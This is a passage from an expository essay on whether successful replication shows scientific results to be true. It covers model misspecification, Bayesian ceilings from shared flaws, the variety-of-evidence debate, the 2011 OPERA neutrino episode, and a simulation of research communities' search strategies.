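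Conditions 2 and 3 depend on each other. A sample that easily reveals a heavily weighted coin may be far too small to separate two complicated models that make similar predictions. In some problems no sample is large enough. Lin and Zhang consider learning causes from data without experiments, where two causal structures can produce the same probabilities for everything researchers observe. For example, a drug might improve memory directly but also disturb sleep, which harms memory by the same amount. The records of who took the drug, how they slept and what they remembered could then look just as they would if the drug had no effect on memory and both the drug and a good memory affected sleep. No method can tell the two cases apart from these records, so none can converge to the truth in both. A randomised experiment could do better, for instance by also controlling how much people sleep.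 Exact cancellation is presumably rare, but near-cancellation would cause much the same trouble in any sample of realistic size.

### When the true model is missing

If condition 1 fails, a community can still settle down, and in 1966 the statistician Robert Berk worked out where. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) credits Berk with the first study of what happens to Bayesian beliefs under misspecification as data accumulate. In well-behaved cases, the posterior concentrates on the candidate that is closest to the truth by a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

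D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) × ln[p(x) / q(x)],

where p(x) is the true probability of outcome x, q(x) is its probability under the candidate, and the sum runs over all possible outcomes. The divergence is zero if the candidate matches the truth exactly and positive otherwise. It measures how strongly an average observation favours the truth over the candidate, on a logarithmic scale. The candidate with the smallest divergence therefore loses least to the truth with each observation, and in the long run it beats all the other candidates.

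Take a fair coin and a community that allows only two possibilities, a 0.4 chance of heads or a 0.7 chance. The divergences are

D(fair‖0.4) = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) ≈ 0.020,

D(fair‖0.7) = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.3) ≈ 0.087.

So 0.4 is closer. If a laboratory gets 50 heads in 100 tosses, its data are about 790 times as probable under 0.4 as under 0.7. A laboratory that always chooses the candidate with the higher likelihood will choose 0.4 whenever fewer than about 55.3% of its tosses are heads, and the chance of that depends on the number of tosses.

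| Tosses per laboratory | Chance of choosing 0.4 |
|---|---|
| 20 | 75% |
| 100 | 86% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% |

With 1,000 tosses each, almost all laboratories reach the same false verdict. They make no procedural mistakes and have no confounds or faulty instruments. Their verdict is false only because the list of candidates omits the true value, 0.5. If 0.5 were added, laboratories with 1,000 tosses would choose it more than 99.9% of the time, so the replication rate would be about the same whether or not the list included the true model.

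A laboratory could still discover the problem by testing whether its winning model fits the data. If the chance of heads were really 0.4, the probability of 500 or more heads in 1,000 tosses would be less than one in a billion. Comparing 0.4 with 0.7 does not test this, however many times the laboratory repeats the comparison. With richer models and noisier data, the misfit is usually much harder to see, and researchers who do see it may blame the measurements.

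Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, prove a version of Berk's result for much larger families of models. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, show by examples that the theorem needs further assumptions beyond a prior that gives some probability to models near the closest one.

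Convergence can also fail when two candidates are equally close to the truth. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, consider a community that tosses a fair coin but allows only 0.2 and 0.8 as the probability of heads. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by four and each tail divides them by four, so 55 heads in 100 tosses, an ordinary result, give odds of about a million to one for 0.8. Another laboratory could easily get 45 heads and be just as sure of 0.2. In this case failed replications would be a useful warning. The paper also describes an earlier result by Peter Grünwald and John Langford for infinitely large models, in which the posterior never settles on the closest candidate and instead keeps moving most of its weight from one bad model to another.

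### True, adequate or useful

Some statisticians would say that we shouldn't worry about whether a model is true. George Box wrote that all models are wrong but some are useful, and few people who fit a straight line to data on human memory think the line is literally how memory works. If no candidate is ever strictly true, condition 1 always fails and no community ever converges on a true model. That answer is uninteresting, so it seems better to ask whether communities find good approximations.

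Berk's theorem is good news on this view, since it implies that a community will often find the best approximation among its candidates. But the best candidate may still be poor, and reproducing the result does not show how poor. For example, 0.4 will reliably give the wrong answer to whether the fair coin favours heads or tails. Which candidate is best also depends on the purpose. Suppose that a drug causes a side effect in 5% of patients, and the candidates are 0.1% and 12%. The lower figure is closer in percentage points, but its divergence is 0.148, against 0.029 for the higher one, because the divergence heavily penalises a model that makes a fairly common event almost impossible. With enough data, laboratories would agree on 12%, although a hospital planning how many patients to treat for the side effect would make a smaller error using 0.1%.

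In *The Scientific Image* (1980), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that science aims only for theories that are empirically adequate, meaning that what they imply about observable things is true. This removes most of premise 5, because a theory of memory storage no longer has to describe a real hidden process. The other premises remain. Empirical adequacy covers all observable events, including those nobody has observed, so scientists still have to generalise from their samples. The 0.4 model is not empirically adequate either, because it gets the frequency of heads wrong.

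Laudan (1997) wrote that what matters about a theory is its ability to solve empirical problems, not whether it is true or probable. On this view, a false model that predicts well can be a complete success, and a community that keeps returning to it has made no mistake. Lin answers that there is still a truth about which model is most useful. A model's predictive accuracy depends on what the world is like, so a community can be wrong about it. Machine learning theorists prove that a method will probably come close to the most accurate predictor, but only among the predictors under consideration.

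A community that wants only useful models therefore still needs a good candidate set, enough data and a reliable method. It also needs to test the models under the conditions in which it intends to use them. In the confounded drug experiment, the claim that people who take the drug will recall more words predicts the result of every faithful replication quite well, but it will fail when a doctor prescribes the drug to patients whose friends read to them at normal speed.

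## How much a successful repetition adds to the evidence

The convergence theorems mostly describe what happens as independent evidence accumulates. Premise 2 of the argument is that replications provide such evidence because their errors are independent. If so, two or three successes can make an unlikely hypothesis almost certain. But if the replications share an error, further successes may soon add almost nothing to the evidence.

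### The case for repetition

Suppose, as an illustration, that 10% of the hypotheses in a field are true, and that every study has 80% power and a 5% false positive rate. The prior odds of a hypothesis are 1 to 9. A positive result is 16 times as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false (0.80/0.05), so after k positive results from k independent studies

odds = (1/9) × 16^k.

One positive result makes the hypothesis 64% probable, two make it 97% probable, and three make it 99.8% probable.

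Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) made this case for replication in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, a response to a 2005 paper in which the epidemiologist John Ioannidis argued that most published findings are false. They agreed with him about single findings. In genetics, for example, only six of 166 reported links between gene variants and common diseases had replicated consistently, though each had been studied at least three times. But Ioannidis had not worked out how much more credible a finding becomes when several studies support it.

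Their formula also covers mixed records. If n studies test a hypothesis, the probability that at least r of them are positive is

B(p, r, n) = Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i), summed from i = r to i = n,

where p is the power if the hypothesis is true and the false positive rate if it is false. With prior odds R, the probability that the hypothesis is true is then

R × B(power, r, n) / [R × B(power, r, n) + B(false positive rate, r, n)].

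Setting r equal to n and R to 1/9 gives the figures above. If R is 1/10 and at least three of ten studies are positive, the hypothesis is 90% probable with 80% power and 74% probable with 20% power. If we know only that at least one of the ten was positive, the probability is only about 20%, even with 80% power, because ten studies of a false hypothesis produce at least one positive result by chance 40% of the time. A hypothesis with prior odds of 1 to 10,000 needs more successes, since at least three positive studies out of ten leave it less than 1% probable.

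For these figures, Moonesinghe and colleagues assume that the studies are identical in design, independent and free of bias. They warn that selective reporting can produce "pseudo" replication.

### A ceiling on what repetition can show

Now drop the assumption of independence. Keep the same illustrative numbers, but suppose that one false hypothesis in ten is tested with a flaw that produces positive results as often as a real effect does. The flaw might be the slow reading in the memory experiment, and every replication copies it. The probabilities of k positive results in a row are

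if the hypothesis is true: 0.8^k,

if it is false: 0.1 × 0.8^k + 0.9 × 0.05^k.

Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio,

1 / [0.1 + 0.9 × (0.05/0.8)^k].

The second term in the brackets shrinks quickly as k grows, but the 0.1 stays, so the ratio approaches 10 and never exceeds it. Multiplying by the prior odds of 1 to 9 gives odds of at most 10 to 9, or a probability of 10/19, about 53%.

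By the same derivation, if a false hypothesis has such a flaw with probability f, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1/f, however many replications succeed and however large they are. Suppose 100 of 1,000 hypotheses are true, and 90 of the 900 false ones have the flaw. Repeated testing eliminates the 810 false hypotheses without the flaw, because they rarely succeed by chance several times in a row. It can't separate the other 90 from the 100 true ones, because both groups succeed equally often.

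A flaw weakens the evidence from repetition mainly when the studies share it. If each study of a false hypothesis instead had an independent 10% chance of being flawed, a single positive result would be just as weak as in the shared case, but each further success would keep adding to the evidence.

| Positive results in a row | No flaws | Separate chance of a flaw in each study | Flaw shared by all studies |
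|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 42% | 42% |
| 2 | 97% | 82% | 52% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 97% | 53% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 53% |

The ceiling depends on how often the flaw produces positive results. If it produces them less often than a real effect would, enough repetitions can distinguish the two. In the earlier drug illustration with 200 people per group, the slow reading produced a significant difference 52% of the time and the real effect produced one 98% of the time. Ten successes out of ten would be more than 500 times as probable under the real effect as under the slow reading. But this comparison only helps someone who knows how large the real effect should be. Someone who would accept any improvement as real cannot use it to distinguish a drug that adds one word from slow reading that adds one word.

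If a flaw always produces positive results, additional successes can make the hypothesis less probable. With the other numbers unchanged, its probability is 41% after two successes, 36% after three and 11% after ten. Studies with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect should occasionally miss it, so a perfect record starts to suggest a flaw.

Ioannidis (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, a reply to critics that shares its main title with the 2005 paper, gives a ceiling of the same form. It applies to studies whose random errors shrink toward zero while a bias remains. If bias turns would-be negative results into reported positives with probability u, the highest probability that a finding can reach is

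1 − u/(R + u).

With prior odds (R) of 1/9 and bias (u) of 0.1, this is again 10/19, or about 53%. A finding can become more than 50% credible only if the bias is smaller than the prior odds.

Goodman and Greenland (2007) objected in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* that the bias term builds in the pessimistic conclusion. Even the "minimal" bias of 10% greatly weakens every study, so in their view Ioannidis's 2005 model in effect assumes that "no study or combination of studies can ever provide convincing evidence". Ioannidis denied claiming this, noting that the credibility of the designs in his paper ranged from 0.1% to 85%. He added that bias is well documented and that researchers should try to reduce it instead of ignoring it.

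The algebra of the ceiling is not in dispute, but its height depends on the probability of a shared flaw, which nobody can determine from the data alone. If that probability is 1% instead of 10%, the ceiling in the illustration rises from 53% to 92%, and if it is 0.1%, to 99%. The objection is also right that a fixed bias should not be applied to every combination of studies, since different studies may have different biases.

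Testing the hypothesis with a second method can raise this ceiling. Suppose that the second method also has a 10% chance of a flaw, independent of any flaw in the first. Both methods are then flawed for only one false hypothesis in a hundred, so the likelihood ratio can reach 100 and the ceiling rises to 100/109, or about 92%. One success with each method makes the hypothesis 82% probable, compared with 52% for two successes with the same method.

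It is hard to make the second method independent of the first. For the memory drug, the second method might be a test of how well people find their way through an unfamiliar town. If the same assistants run it and still know who has taken the drug, they may give that group clearer directions. Suppose a flaw in the word test gives the town test a 50% chance of being flawed too. Both are then flawed 5% of the time, and the ceiling is only 69%.

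### Whether varied evidence is always better

The variety-of-evidence thesis in philosophy holds that, other things being equal, more varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly. The thesis has exceptions, although most scientists would probably take it for granted.

Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, found some of them with a simple model. A hypothesis has a testable consequence, and an instrument reports whether the consequence holds. The instrument is either perfectly reliable, with probability r, or a randomiser that gives a positive report with probability a whatever the truth is. They then compare two positive reports from one instrument with one positive report from each of two independent instruments. The single instrument gives more support whenever

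(1 − a) × (1 − r) > 1/2.

In one example, the hypothesis starts at 50%. Each instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one gives a positive report at random 20% of the time. The consequence being tested has a 90% chance of holding if the hypothesis is true and a 10% chance if it is false. Two positive reports from one instrument raise the hypothesis to 80%, but one positive report from each of two instruments raises it only to 77%. An unreliable instrument would give two positive reports only 4% of the time, so agreement between reports from the same instrument is a sign that it works. The probability that it is reliable rises from 20% to 38% after one positive report and to 76% after two, and this increase outweighs the benefit of using independent instruments.

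The result depends on unreliable instruments giving inconsistent reports. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects that scientists usually worry about a different kind of unreliability. An economist who suspects that a correlation is misleading would learn nothing by running the same command on the same data again, because the number would be the same. In Claveau's model, an unreliable source is therefore biased and always reports in one direction. A second positive report from the same source then adds nothing, and two fully independent sources always give more support than one source used twice.

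This is the extreme case of the shared-error ceiling. In the illustration above, the second success raised the probability from 42% to 52% only because it helped to rule out chance. Claveau's sources make no chance errors, so the first report already raises the probability to the ceiling.

Exceptions to the variety-of-evidence thesis reappeared when Claveau allowed sources to be partly independent, but only for sources with less than an 18% chance of being reliable. The thesis could therefore still be defended as a claim about reasonably trustworthy evidence. In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier show that this defence fails when pieces of evidence can also test different consequences of the hypothesis.

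One of their numerical examples can be put in medical terms. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease. Each of two antibodies appears in 33% of people with the disease and in 1% of people without it. The laboratory has a 75% chance of being reliable. If it is unreliable, it has a 33% chance of reporting every test as positive, and otherwise it reports every test as negative. A positive test for one antibody raises the probability of disease to 79%. Repeating that test leaves the probability at 79%, but a positive test for the other antibody from the same laboratory lowers it to 67%.

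Even a sick patient would seldom have both antibodies, so two positive tests make it more likely that the laboratory reports every test as positive. The probability of that bias rises from 8% to 39% after one positive test and to 67% after two. The laboratory was probably reliable at the outset, so a sensible person could still have used its results as evidence. The researchers conclude that the thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb".

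The exceptions weaken the usual advice less than this suggests. In the example, the patient's doctor varied the prediction but kept the same laboratory. Claveau and Grenier also prove that, with biased sources, two positive reports from fully independent sources always support the hypothesis more than two from a single source, whether the reports concern one consequence or two. If the sources are only partly independent, there are again exceptions, even when the sources are probably reliable.

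*Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (Osimani and Landes, 2021) uses a more realistic model, in which reliable instruments sometimes err by chance and biased instruments sometimes give negative reports. They argue that varied evidence still confirms a hypothesis less than repeated evidence in some cases, but in considerably fewer than in earlier models, and not in most realistic cases, where biased instruments are very biased. Their model also captures the suspicion that a long run of perfect agreement is too good to be true, which never arises with Bovens and Hartmann's randomising instruments.

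A summary in Osimani and Landes's *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis* gives the example of a drug company that may have biased the trials it paid for. Whether to repeat a sponsored trial or run an unsponsored one depends on how their ratios of true to false positives compare. Suppose that an unsponsored trial has the usual 80% power and 5% false positive rate, and that a biased sponsored trial always detects a real effect. Repeating the sponsored trial would then be better only if its false positive rate were between 5% and 6.25%, which would mean it was hardly biased at all. With any larger bias, an unsponsored trial would be better.

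### The neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

In 2011 and 2012, physicists reported a result, repeated it successfully and then corrected it, all within nine months. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was sending neutrinos through about 730 kilometres of rock to the OPERA detector, in an underground laboratory at Gran Sasso in Italy. Neutrinos are very light particles that rarely interact with matter. In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration reported that the neutrinos were arriving about 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. If the measurement was right, they exceeded the speed limit set by Einstein's theory of relativity by about one part in 40,000.

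Chance was very unlikely to explain the result, which was about six standard errors from zero and based on some 16,000 neutrinos. Nearly all the remaining doubt concerned systematic error. The collaboration published its measurement, continued its own checks, and said in a statement that Claveau quotes that it was "looking forward to independent measurements".

The length of the pulses was one possible source of error. CERN made the neutrinos by firing protons at a target in pulses of about 10 microseconds, more than 150 times as long as the reported 60 nanoseconds. The physicists couldn't tell when in a pulse a given neutrino had set out, so they compared the overall shape of the proton pulses with the spread of arrival times. A mistake in that comparison could have created the effect.

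CERN therefore sent pulses only about 3 nanoseconds long in October and November 2011, which fixed each neutrino's departure time almost exactly. OPERA detected 20 neutrinos from these pulses, and they too arrived about 60 nanoseconds early. This successful repetition was more than routine because it removed a flaw that critics had proposed.

In February 2012 the collaboration announced that it had found two faults in its timing equipment. A loose fibre-optic cable had delayed the GPS time signal to the detector's master clock, so the clock ran behind and the neutrinos seemed to arrive roughly 70 nanoseconds too early. A small error in the clock's frequency partly offset this effect. The short-pulse test had used the same cable and clock.

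Other detectors supplied independent checks. Cosmic-ray particles that passed through both OPERA and its neighbour LVD showed that OPERA's clock was off by about 70 nanoseconds from 2008 until late 2011. In March 2012 another neighbour, ICARUS, reported that neutrinos from the short pulses travelled at the speed of light, within the margin of error. In May, CERN sent more short pulses, and four detectors at Gran Sasso, including a repaired OPERA, measured speeds consistent with that of light. OPERA's earlier data also agreed once they were corrected for the two faults.

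Claveau argues that an exact rerun of the original experiment would have left physicists indifferent, because they already suspected a systematic error that it would reproduce. The short-pulse test was better than an exact rerun, but it varied only the part of the experiment that was working correctly. ICARUS had its own detector but was not fully independent, because it used the same beam and a timing fault at CERN could have misled both teams.

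A numerical example shows why the repeat persuaded so few physicists. Suppose the prior odds of faster-than-light neutrinos were one in a million, and there was a 1% chance of a hidden timing fault that would produce this result. The ceiling on the odds is then about one in 10,000, and the original measurement had already brought them close to it, leaving the repeat little to add. A low prior would have been reasonable because neutrinos from a supernova seen in 1987 had reached Earth within hours of its light after travelling for about 168,000 years. At the speed OPERA reported, they would have arrived about four years before the light, though they had far less energy than CERN's neutrinos and might in principle have behaved differently.

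### Norton's case against a universal principle

Physicists judged the OPERA results by what they already knew about relativity, supernovae and clocks. The philosopher John Norton thinks evidence always depends on such background knowledge. In *Replicability of Experiment* (2015), he considers the principle that successful replication is a good indicator that an experiment reveals a real effect, and that failed replication is a good indicator that it does not. He argues that no version of this principle holds universally.

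The principle is vague. It gives no general test for whether two experiments count as the same, and it leaves unclear how strong a "good indicator" is and how to weigh three successes against two failures. Norton's more serious objection is that scientists sometimes follow the principle and sometimes reasonably set it aside. A defender would have to add a rule for when it applies, and Norton doubts that anyone can supply one that does more than restate that the principle has exceptions.

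Norton's alternative is part of a wider "material theory of induction", according to which facts about the subject rather than general rules justify inferences from evidence. He sorts the relevant background facts into two classes. Class A covers the conditions under which a real effect would show up in the experiment, and class B covers those that could imitate or hide the effect. Repeating an experiment with different people, materials and laboratories tests for some class B problems but does not directly test class A.

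In the 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren took stomach samples from 100 patients and found a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, associated with gastritis and ulcers. The editors of the *Lancet* wanted to publish the full paper but could find no reviewers who believed it, since most doctors thought that bacteria could not live in stomach acid. A colleague, Martin Skirrow, repeated the work and got similar results, and the journal published the paper. By 1987 researchers around the world had found the bacterium too. Replication strengthened the evidence in this case, as the principle says it should, once scientists accepted the class A fact that such bacteria can survive in the stomach.

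Replication could not settle the dispute over cold fusion, although the case looks like an equally simple failure to replicate. In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature by passing a current through heavy water with palladium electrodes. A panel that advised the US government that year listed five experiments that had found excess heat and thirteen that had not. Norton doubts that such a mixed record could justify the panel's firm rejection. The physics mattered more, because fusion on the claimed scale should have produced about a billion times as many neutrons as the chemists reported, enough by one estimate to kill everyone in the room. Supporters of cold fusion also appealed to replication. They counted the successes in much the same record and concluded that nuclear theory was incomplete.

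In the other two cases, scientists set the principle aside. The Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 found no sign that the Earth moves through an "ether" that carries light. In 1925 Dayton Miller, president of the American Physical Society, repeated it on Mount Wilson with one of the most sensitive instruments of its kind and measured an ether wind of 10 kilometres per second. Physicists kept relativity, and Einstein privately blamed temperature for Miller's result. The data also didn't fit a real ether wind, whose direction should go round the compass once a day as the Earth turns. Instead, 95% of the readings pointed north-west. In 1955 Robert Shankland and colleagues re-analysed Miller's data and traced the effect to temperature differences.

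In the remaining case, randomised trials published in 1988 and 1999 reported that heart patients did better when strangers prayed for them. Sceptics, some of them religious, were not persuaded, because they saw no reason to expect divine intervention to show up in recovery statistics. In 2001 Leonard Leibovici published a trial in which people prayed in 2000 for patients who had been in hospital between 1990 and 1996. The prayer group had had shorter fevers and hospital stays. Leibovici later explained that he wrote the article as a spoof, to ask whether anyone should believe a trial that looks sound but tests something impossible.

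The prayer trials are a weak example of successful replication. Norton himself reports that one review found positive results in only two of five trials, and that a later review of ten trials found the evidence equivocal. The spoof is a better example of how little a successful repetition can add, because its result would probably have persuaded few people even if someone had repeated it.

A Bayesian could accept all four verdicts and still defend Bayes's rule as a general one, with background facts supplying the numbers, including the prior odds and the probability of a shared flaw. Leibovici gave this explanation himself, writing that a trial can't really change an "infinitesimally low" prior probability. Norton rejects even Bayesianism as a universal logic of induction. But both sides agree that a count of successes is not enough to show how strong the evidence is, which is the point that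 matters most for premise 2.

### Belew's reply

Belew (2025), in *Replication is an epistemic principle in material theory of induction*, accepts that replication is not a law of logic but thinks that Norton dismisses it too quickly. Belew distinguishes induction as a relation of support between propositions from induction as the process by which people form new beliefs from old ones. Replication fails as a principle of induction in the first sense, but Belew argues that it succeeds in the second, because scientists use it to decide which results and background facts are stable enough to rely on.

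A principle about replication need not define "the same experiment" strictly, because a strict definition would make it harder to use comparisons between different methods. Biologists, for example, can block a gene by mutating it, by interfering with its RNA or by disabling its protein. They become more confident in a result when the three methods agree, but disagreement can also be informative. If interfering with the RNA has an effect but mutating the gene does not, the animal may have compensated for the mutation as it developed.

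Belew also argues that background facts can themselves come from replication. Einstein's explanation of Miller's result was a conjecture in the 1920s. In Belew's view, it became an established fact because Shankland's team replicated the effect by varying the temperature. Norton, however, describes the team's 1955 work as a re-analysis of Miller's existing data, which would not be a replication in the sense used here. This weakens the example, but the general point still holds, since many of the facts that scientists now take for granted came from experiments that others repeated.

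Belew cites the diabetes drug metformin as a counterexample to Norton's class A requirement. Doctors in Britain and elsewhere in Europe began prescribing it in 1958 and kept doing so because it consistently lowered blood sugar, although researchers still have not identified its precise molecular target. Laboratories have likewise used serum from unborn calves to grow cells since the late 1950s without fully knowing which ingredients make it effective. On this view, the right reason to reject homeopathy is that rigorous trials have not shown it to work better than a placebo, not that its remedies contain no active ingredient.

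These cases refute the idea that scientists need to know a mechanism, but Norton probably doesn't hold it. For a drug trial, Norton asks only that there be "at least some possibility" that the treatment could produce the effect. A chemical swallowed in substantial doses easily meets that condition, but pure water arguably does not. Norton and Belew instead disagree over how much repeated success should count when the effect seems impossible. Belew would take it seriously if the trials were rigorous enough. Given the ceiling, that is reasonable only if the chance of a flaw common to all the trials is small compared with the prior odds.

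Belew offers several ways in which replication could justify beliefs. According to one, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, and replication is such a process. The earlier illustration suggests that replication's reliability varies from field to field. Accepting a hypothesis after three successes is right 99.8% of the time in a field with no shared flaws, but only 53% of the time in a field where one in ten false hypotheses has a shared flaw. A scientist following the same procedure in both fields might be unable to tell them apart.

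Another of Belew's suggestions is more promising because it concerns the method instead of the individual result. AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes, became credible when laboratories determined many of the shapes by X-ray crystallography and similar techniques and found that the predictions matched. Such checks make it less likely that the method has a serious hidden flaw. If they lower that probability from 10% to 1%, the ceiling in the illustration rises from 53% to 92% for every hypothesis that researchers test with the method, provided that the new cases resemble the ones they checked.

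## A simulated community with reproducible results and little truth

Premise 3 of the argument is that a community tests the true model, and tests it often enough. A community can violate this premise even if all its experiments are flawless, and its results may still replicate very well.

Suppose that people recall more words if they take the memory drug and also if they sleep well. Three models are available: only the drug matters, only sleep matters, or both matter. The last is true, but nobody ever tests it. Scientists keep comparing the other two on new data, and the community accepts whichever fits better. Suppose the drug-only model wins 95% of these comparisons. A replication agrees with the original experiment if the drug-only model wins both times or loses both times, which has probability

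0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905.

So 90.5% of replications succeed. The community accepts the drug-only model 95% of the time and the sleep-only model 5% of the time, and it never accepts the true model. Further replications would not change this. If the scientists kept a tally of past results, they would only grow more confident in the drug-only model.

In the 2019 paper that defined first passage time and stickiness, Devezer and colleagues use a three-model example of this kind and call its search strategy "bizarre". They then simulate a community whose strategies look much more reasonable. Baumgaertner and colleagues had shown in a companion paper that a biased method can make false results reproducible, but the simulated scientists use standard methods, make no measurement errors, and never cheat or select their results. Anything that goes wrong must therefore come from the choice of models to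 test, random noise, or the rule for updating the consensus.

### How the simulation works

The simulation is an agent-based model, a computer program in which many simple individuals follow fixed rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* traces the method to the 1970s and 1980s. The method is especially useful here because the programmer decides what the truth is. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (2026), a more recent simulation study, points out that this makes it possible to check whether a consensus is correct as well as whether scientists reach one.

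Each candidate model is an equation that predicts an outcome y from up to three factors. In the memory example, y could be the number of words recalled, x₁ the dose of the drug, x₂ hours of sleep and x₃ age. One of the models is

y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₁₂x₁x₂ + ε,

where scientists estimate the β coefficients from data and ε is random error. The term x₁x₂ is an interaction, which means that the effect of the drug depends on how long a person has slept. Every model includes x₁, and a model with an interaction must also include the simpler terms that make it up. These rules leave 14 models, the most complex of which has seven terms. The true model is always one of the 14, so the candidate set is never at fault.

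Each step of the simulation tests the community's consensus model as follows:

1. The program picks a scientist at random.
2. The scientist proposes a rival to the consensus model.
3. The true model generates 100 new observations.
4. The scientist fits both models to these observations and scores them.
5. The model with the lower score becomes the consensus.

The scientists use Akaike's criterion in half of the simulations and Schwarz's in the other half. Under Akaike's criterion, they choose a model with an extra term over one without it only if the term lowers −2 ln L by more than 2, where L is the likelihood of the data. Under Schwarz's, with 100 observations, the term must lower −2 ln L by more than ln 100, or about 4.6.

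The community discards the data after each step, and it replaces a consensus model after one defeat, even if that model has won fifty comparisons in a row.

### Four search strategies

The scientists differ only in how they choose what to test. A theory tester makes a small change to the consensus model, adding or dropping one factor. A maverick ignores the consensus and picks one of the 14 models at random. A boundary tester adds an interaction to the consensus model, to see whether a known effect depends on something else. For example, if the community believes that the drug and sleep have separate effects, a boundary tester might ask whether the drug works better in well-rested people. Researchers in many disciplines develop theories this way.

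The remaining type, the replicator, repeats the previous scientist's comparison with new data. The replication succeeds if the same model wins again.

Without replicators, the probability that the consensus moves from model i to model j in one step is

P(i → j) = P(j beats i) × Σ P(strategy) × P(strategy proposes j when the consensus is i),

where the sum runs over the strategies and P(strategy) is the share of scientists who follow each one. In a community of mavericks, the true model has a 1 in 14 chance of being the next proposal. If it would beat the current consensus 90% of the time, the community has a 6.4% chance of moving to the truth at each step, and it will take about 16 steps on average.

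A replicator's choice depends on the previous step as well as the current consensus, which makes the formula much more complicated, so Devezer and colleagues ran simulations instead. They used three true models: one with two factors and no interactions, one with three factors and one interaction, and one with three factors and all three two-way interactions. The variance of the random error was a quarter of the typical size of the outcome, equal to it, or four times as large. In four of the five communities, 99% of the scientists followed one strategy and the other 1% were divided equally among the other three strategies. The fifth community was an equal mix of all four. With two scoring criteria, this makes 90 combinations, and they ran each one 100 times for 11,000 steps. They ignored the first 1,000 steps of every run except when they measured how long a community took to find the truth.

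### Perfect reproducibility, almost no truth

The medians below come from the slides of *Toward a theory of scientific discovery and reproducibility*, a 2019 conference talk by Baumgaertner, Buzbas and colleagues. Stickiness is again the chance of keeping the true model for one more step.

| Community | Steps to first find the truth | Share of time on the truth | Stickiness | Successful replications |
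|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly replicators | 820.5 | 23.9% | 90.8% | 89.9% |
| Mostly theory testers | 403.5 | 30.6% | 97.7% | 93.1% |
| Mostly mavericks | 16 | 40.1% | 93.0% | 90.3% |
| Mostly boundary testers | 1,592.5 | 0.3% | 90.0% | 100.0% |
| Equal mix | 29 | 26.0% | 91.9% | 90.2% |

The boundary testers have the most reproducible results but hold the true model for the least time. Their reproducibility also hardly varies, with the middle half of their runs falling within a hundredth of a percentage point of one another. Mavericks find the true model about 100 times as fast and hold it for much longer, although a tenth of their replications fail.

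A replication rate of 90% is less impressive here than it would be for a significance test. If one model beats another with probability w, an original experiment and its replication agree with probability w² + (1 − w)², which is never below 50%. Agreement also includes cases in which a very poor proposed model loses both times.

In most of the communities, replications succeed somewhat more often while the consensus is true. For mavericks, the median success rate is 97.5% while the consensus is true, compared with 90.3% overall. Treating these medians as the averages of a single community shows roughly how much one replication changes the probability that the consensus is true. That probability is 40% before the replication, about 43% after a success and about 10% after a failure. This supports the weaker form of premise 1, that true results replicate more often than false ones, but one success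 adds very little evidence that the consensus is true.

### Why the boundary testers fail

Boundary testers only add interactions, so every model they propose contains at least one. When the true model has two factors and no interactions, they cannot propose it, and the community has to wait for a theory tester or a maverick to do so. These two types make up only two thirds of 1% of the population, so the program picks one of them every 150 steps on average, and that scientist may well propose another false model.

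If the community does reach the true model, the boundary testers immediately start comparing it with more complex models. Chance sometimes favours an unnecessary interaction, and once that interaction is in the consensus model, no boundary tester will question it again. The community therefore keeps moving toward the most complex model.

The measures in the table fit this explanation. A stickiness of 90% means the community leaves the truth after ten steps on average. If it then takes about 1,600 steps to return, it spends roughly 0.6% of its time on the truth. The simulated median is 0.3%, which is close enough for such a rough calculation.

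According to Devezer and colleagues, the results are reproducible because boundary testers often compare two false models that make very different predictions. The same model then wins nearly every time, as in the example with the drug and sleep. Another, less interesting reason may be that a boundary tester has no interaction left to add when the consensus is already the most complex model. If she then leaves the consensus as it is, a replicator who repeats her step will always agree with her.

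How badly the boundary testers are doing is also debatable. Every candidate is a special case of the most complex model, with some coefficients set to zero. A community that accepts the most complex model has not ruled out the truth, and if the data are fairly clean, its estimates of the unnecessary coefficients should be small and its predictions quite good. Its mistake is to believe in interactions that do not exist, which matters to someone who wants to know how memory works but much less to someone who only wants to predict test scores. The simulation counts a consensus as true only if it has exactly the right terms, so an overcomplicated model counts as no better than one that leaves out sleep altogether.

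The failure also depends on how strictly the scientists follow their strategies. The results above come from "hard" strategies, in which a boundary tester proposes only added interactions. Devezer and colleagues also ran the simulations with "soft" strategies, which allow occasional proposals of other kinds.

| Community | Median steps to the truth, hard strategies | Median steps to the truth, soft strategies |
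|---|---|---|
| Mostly replicators | 820.5 | 815 |
| Mostly theory testers | 403.5 | 80 |
| Mostly mavericks | 16 | 16 |
| Mostly boundary testers | 1,592.5 | 18 |
| Equal mix | 29 | 25 |

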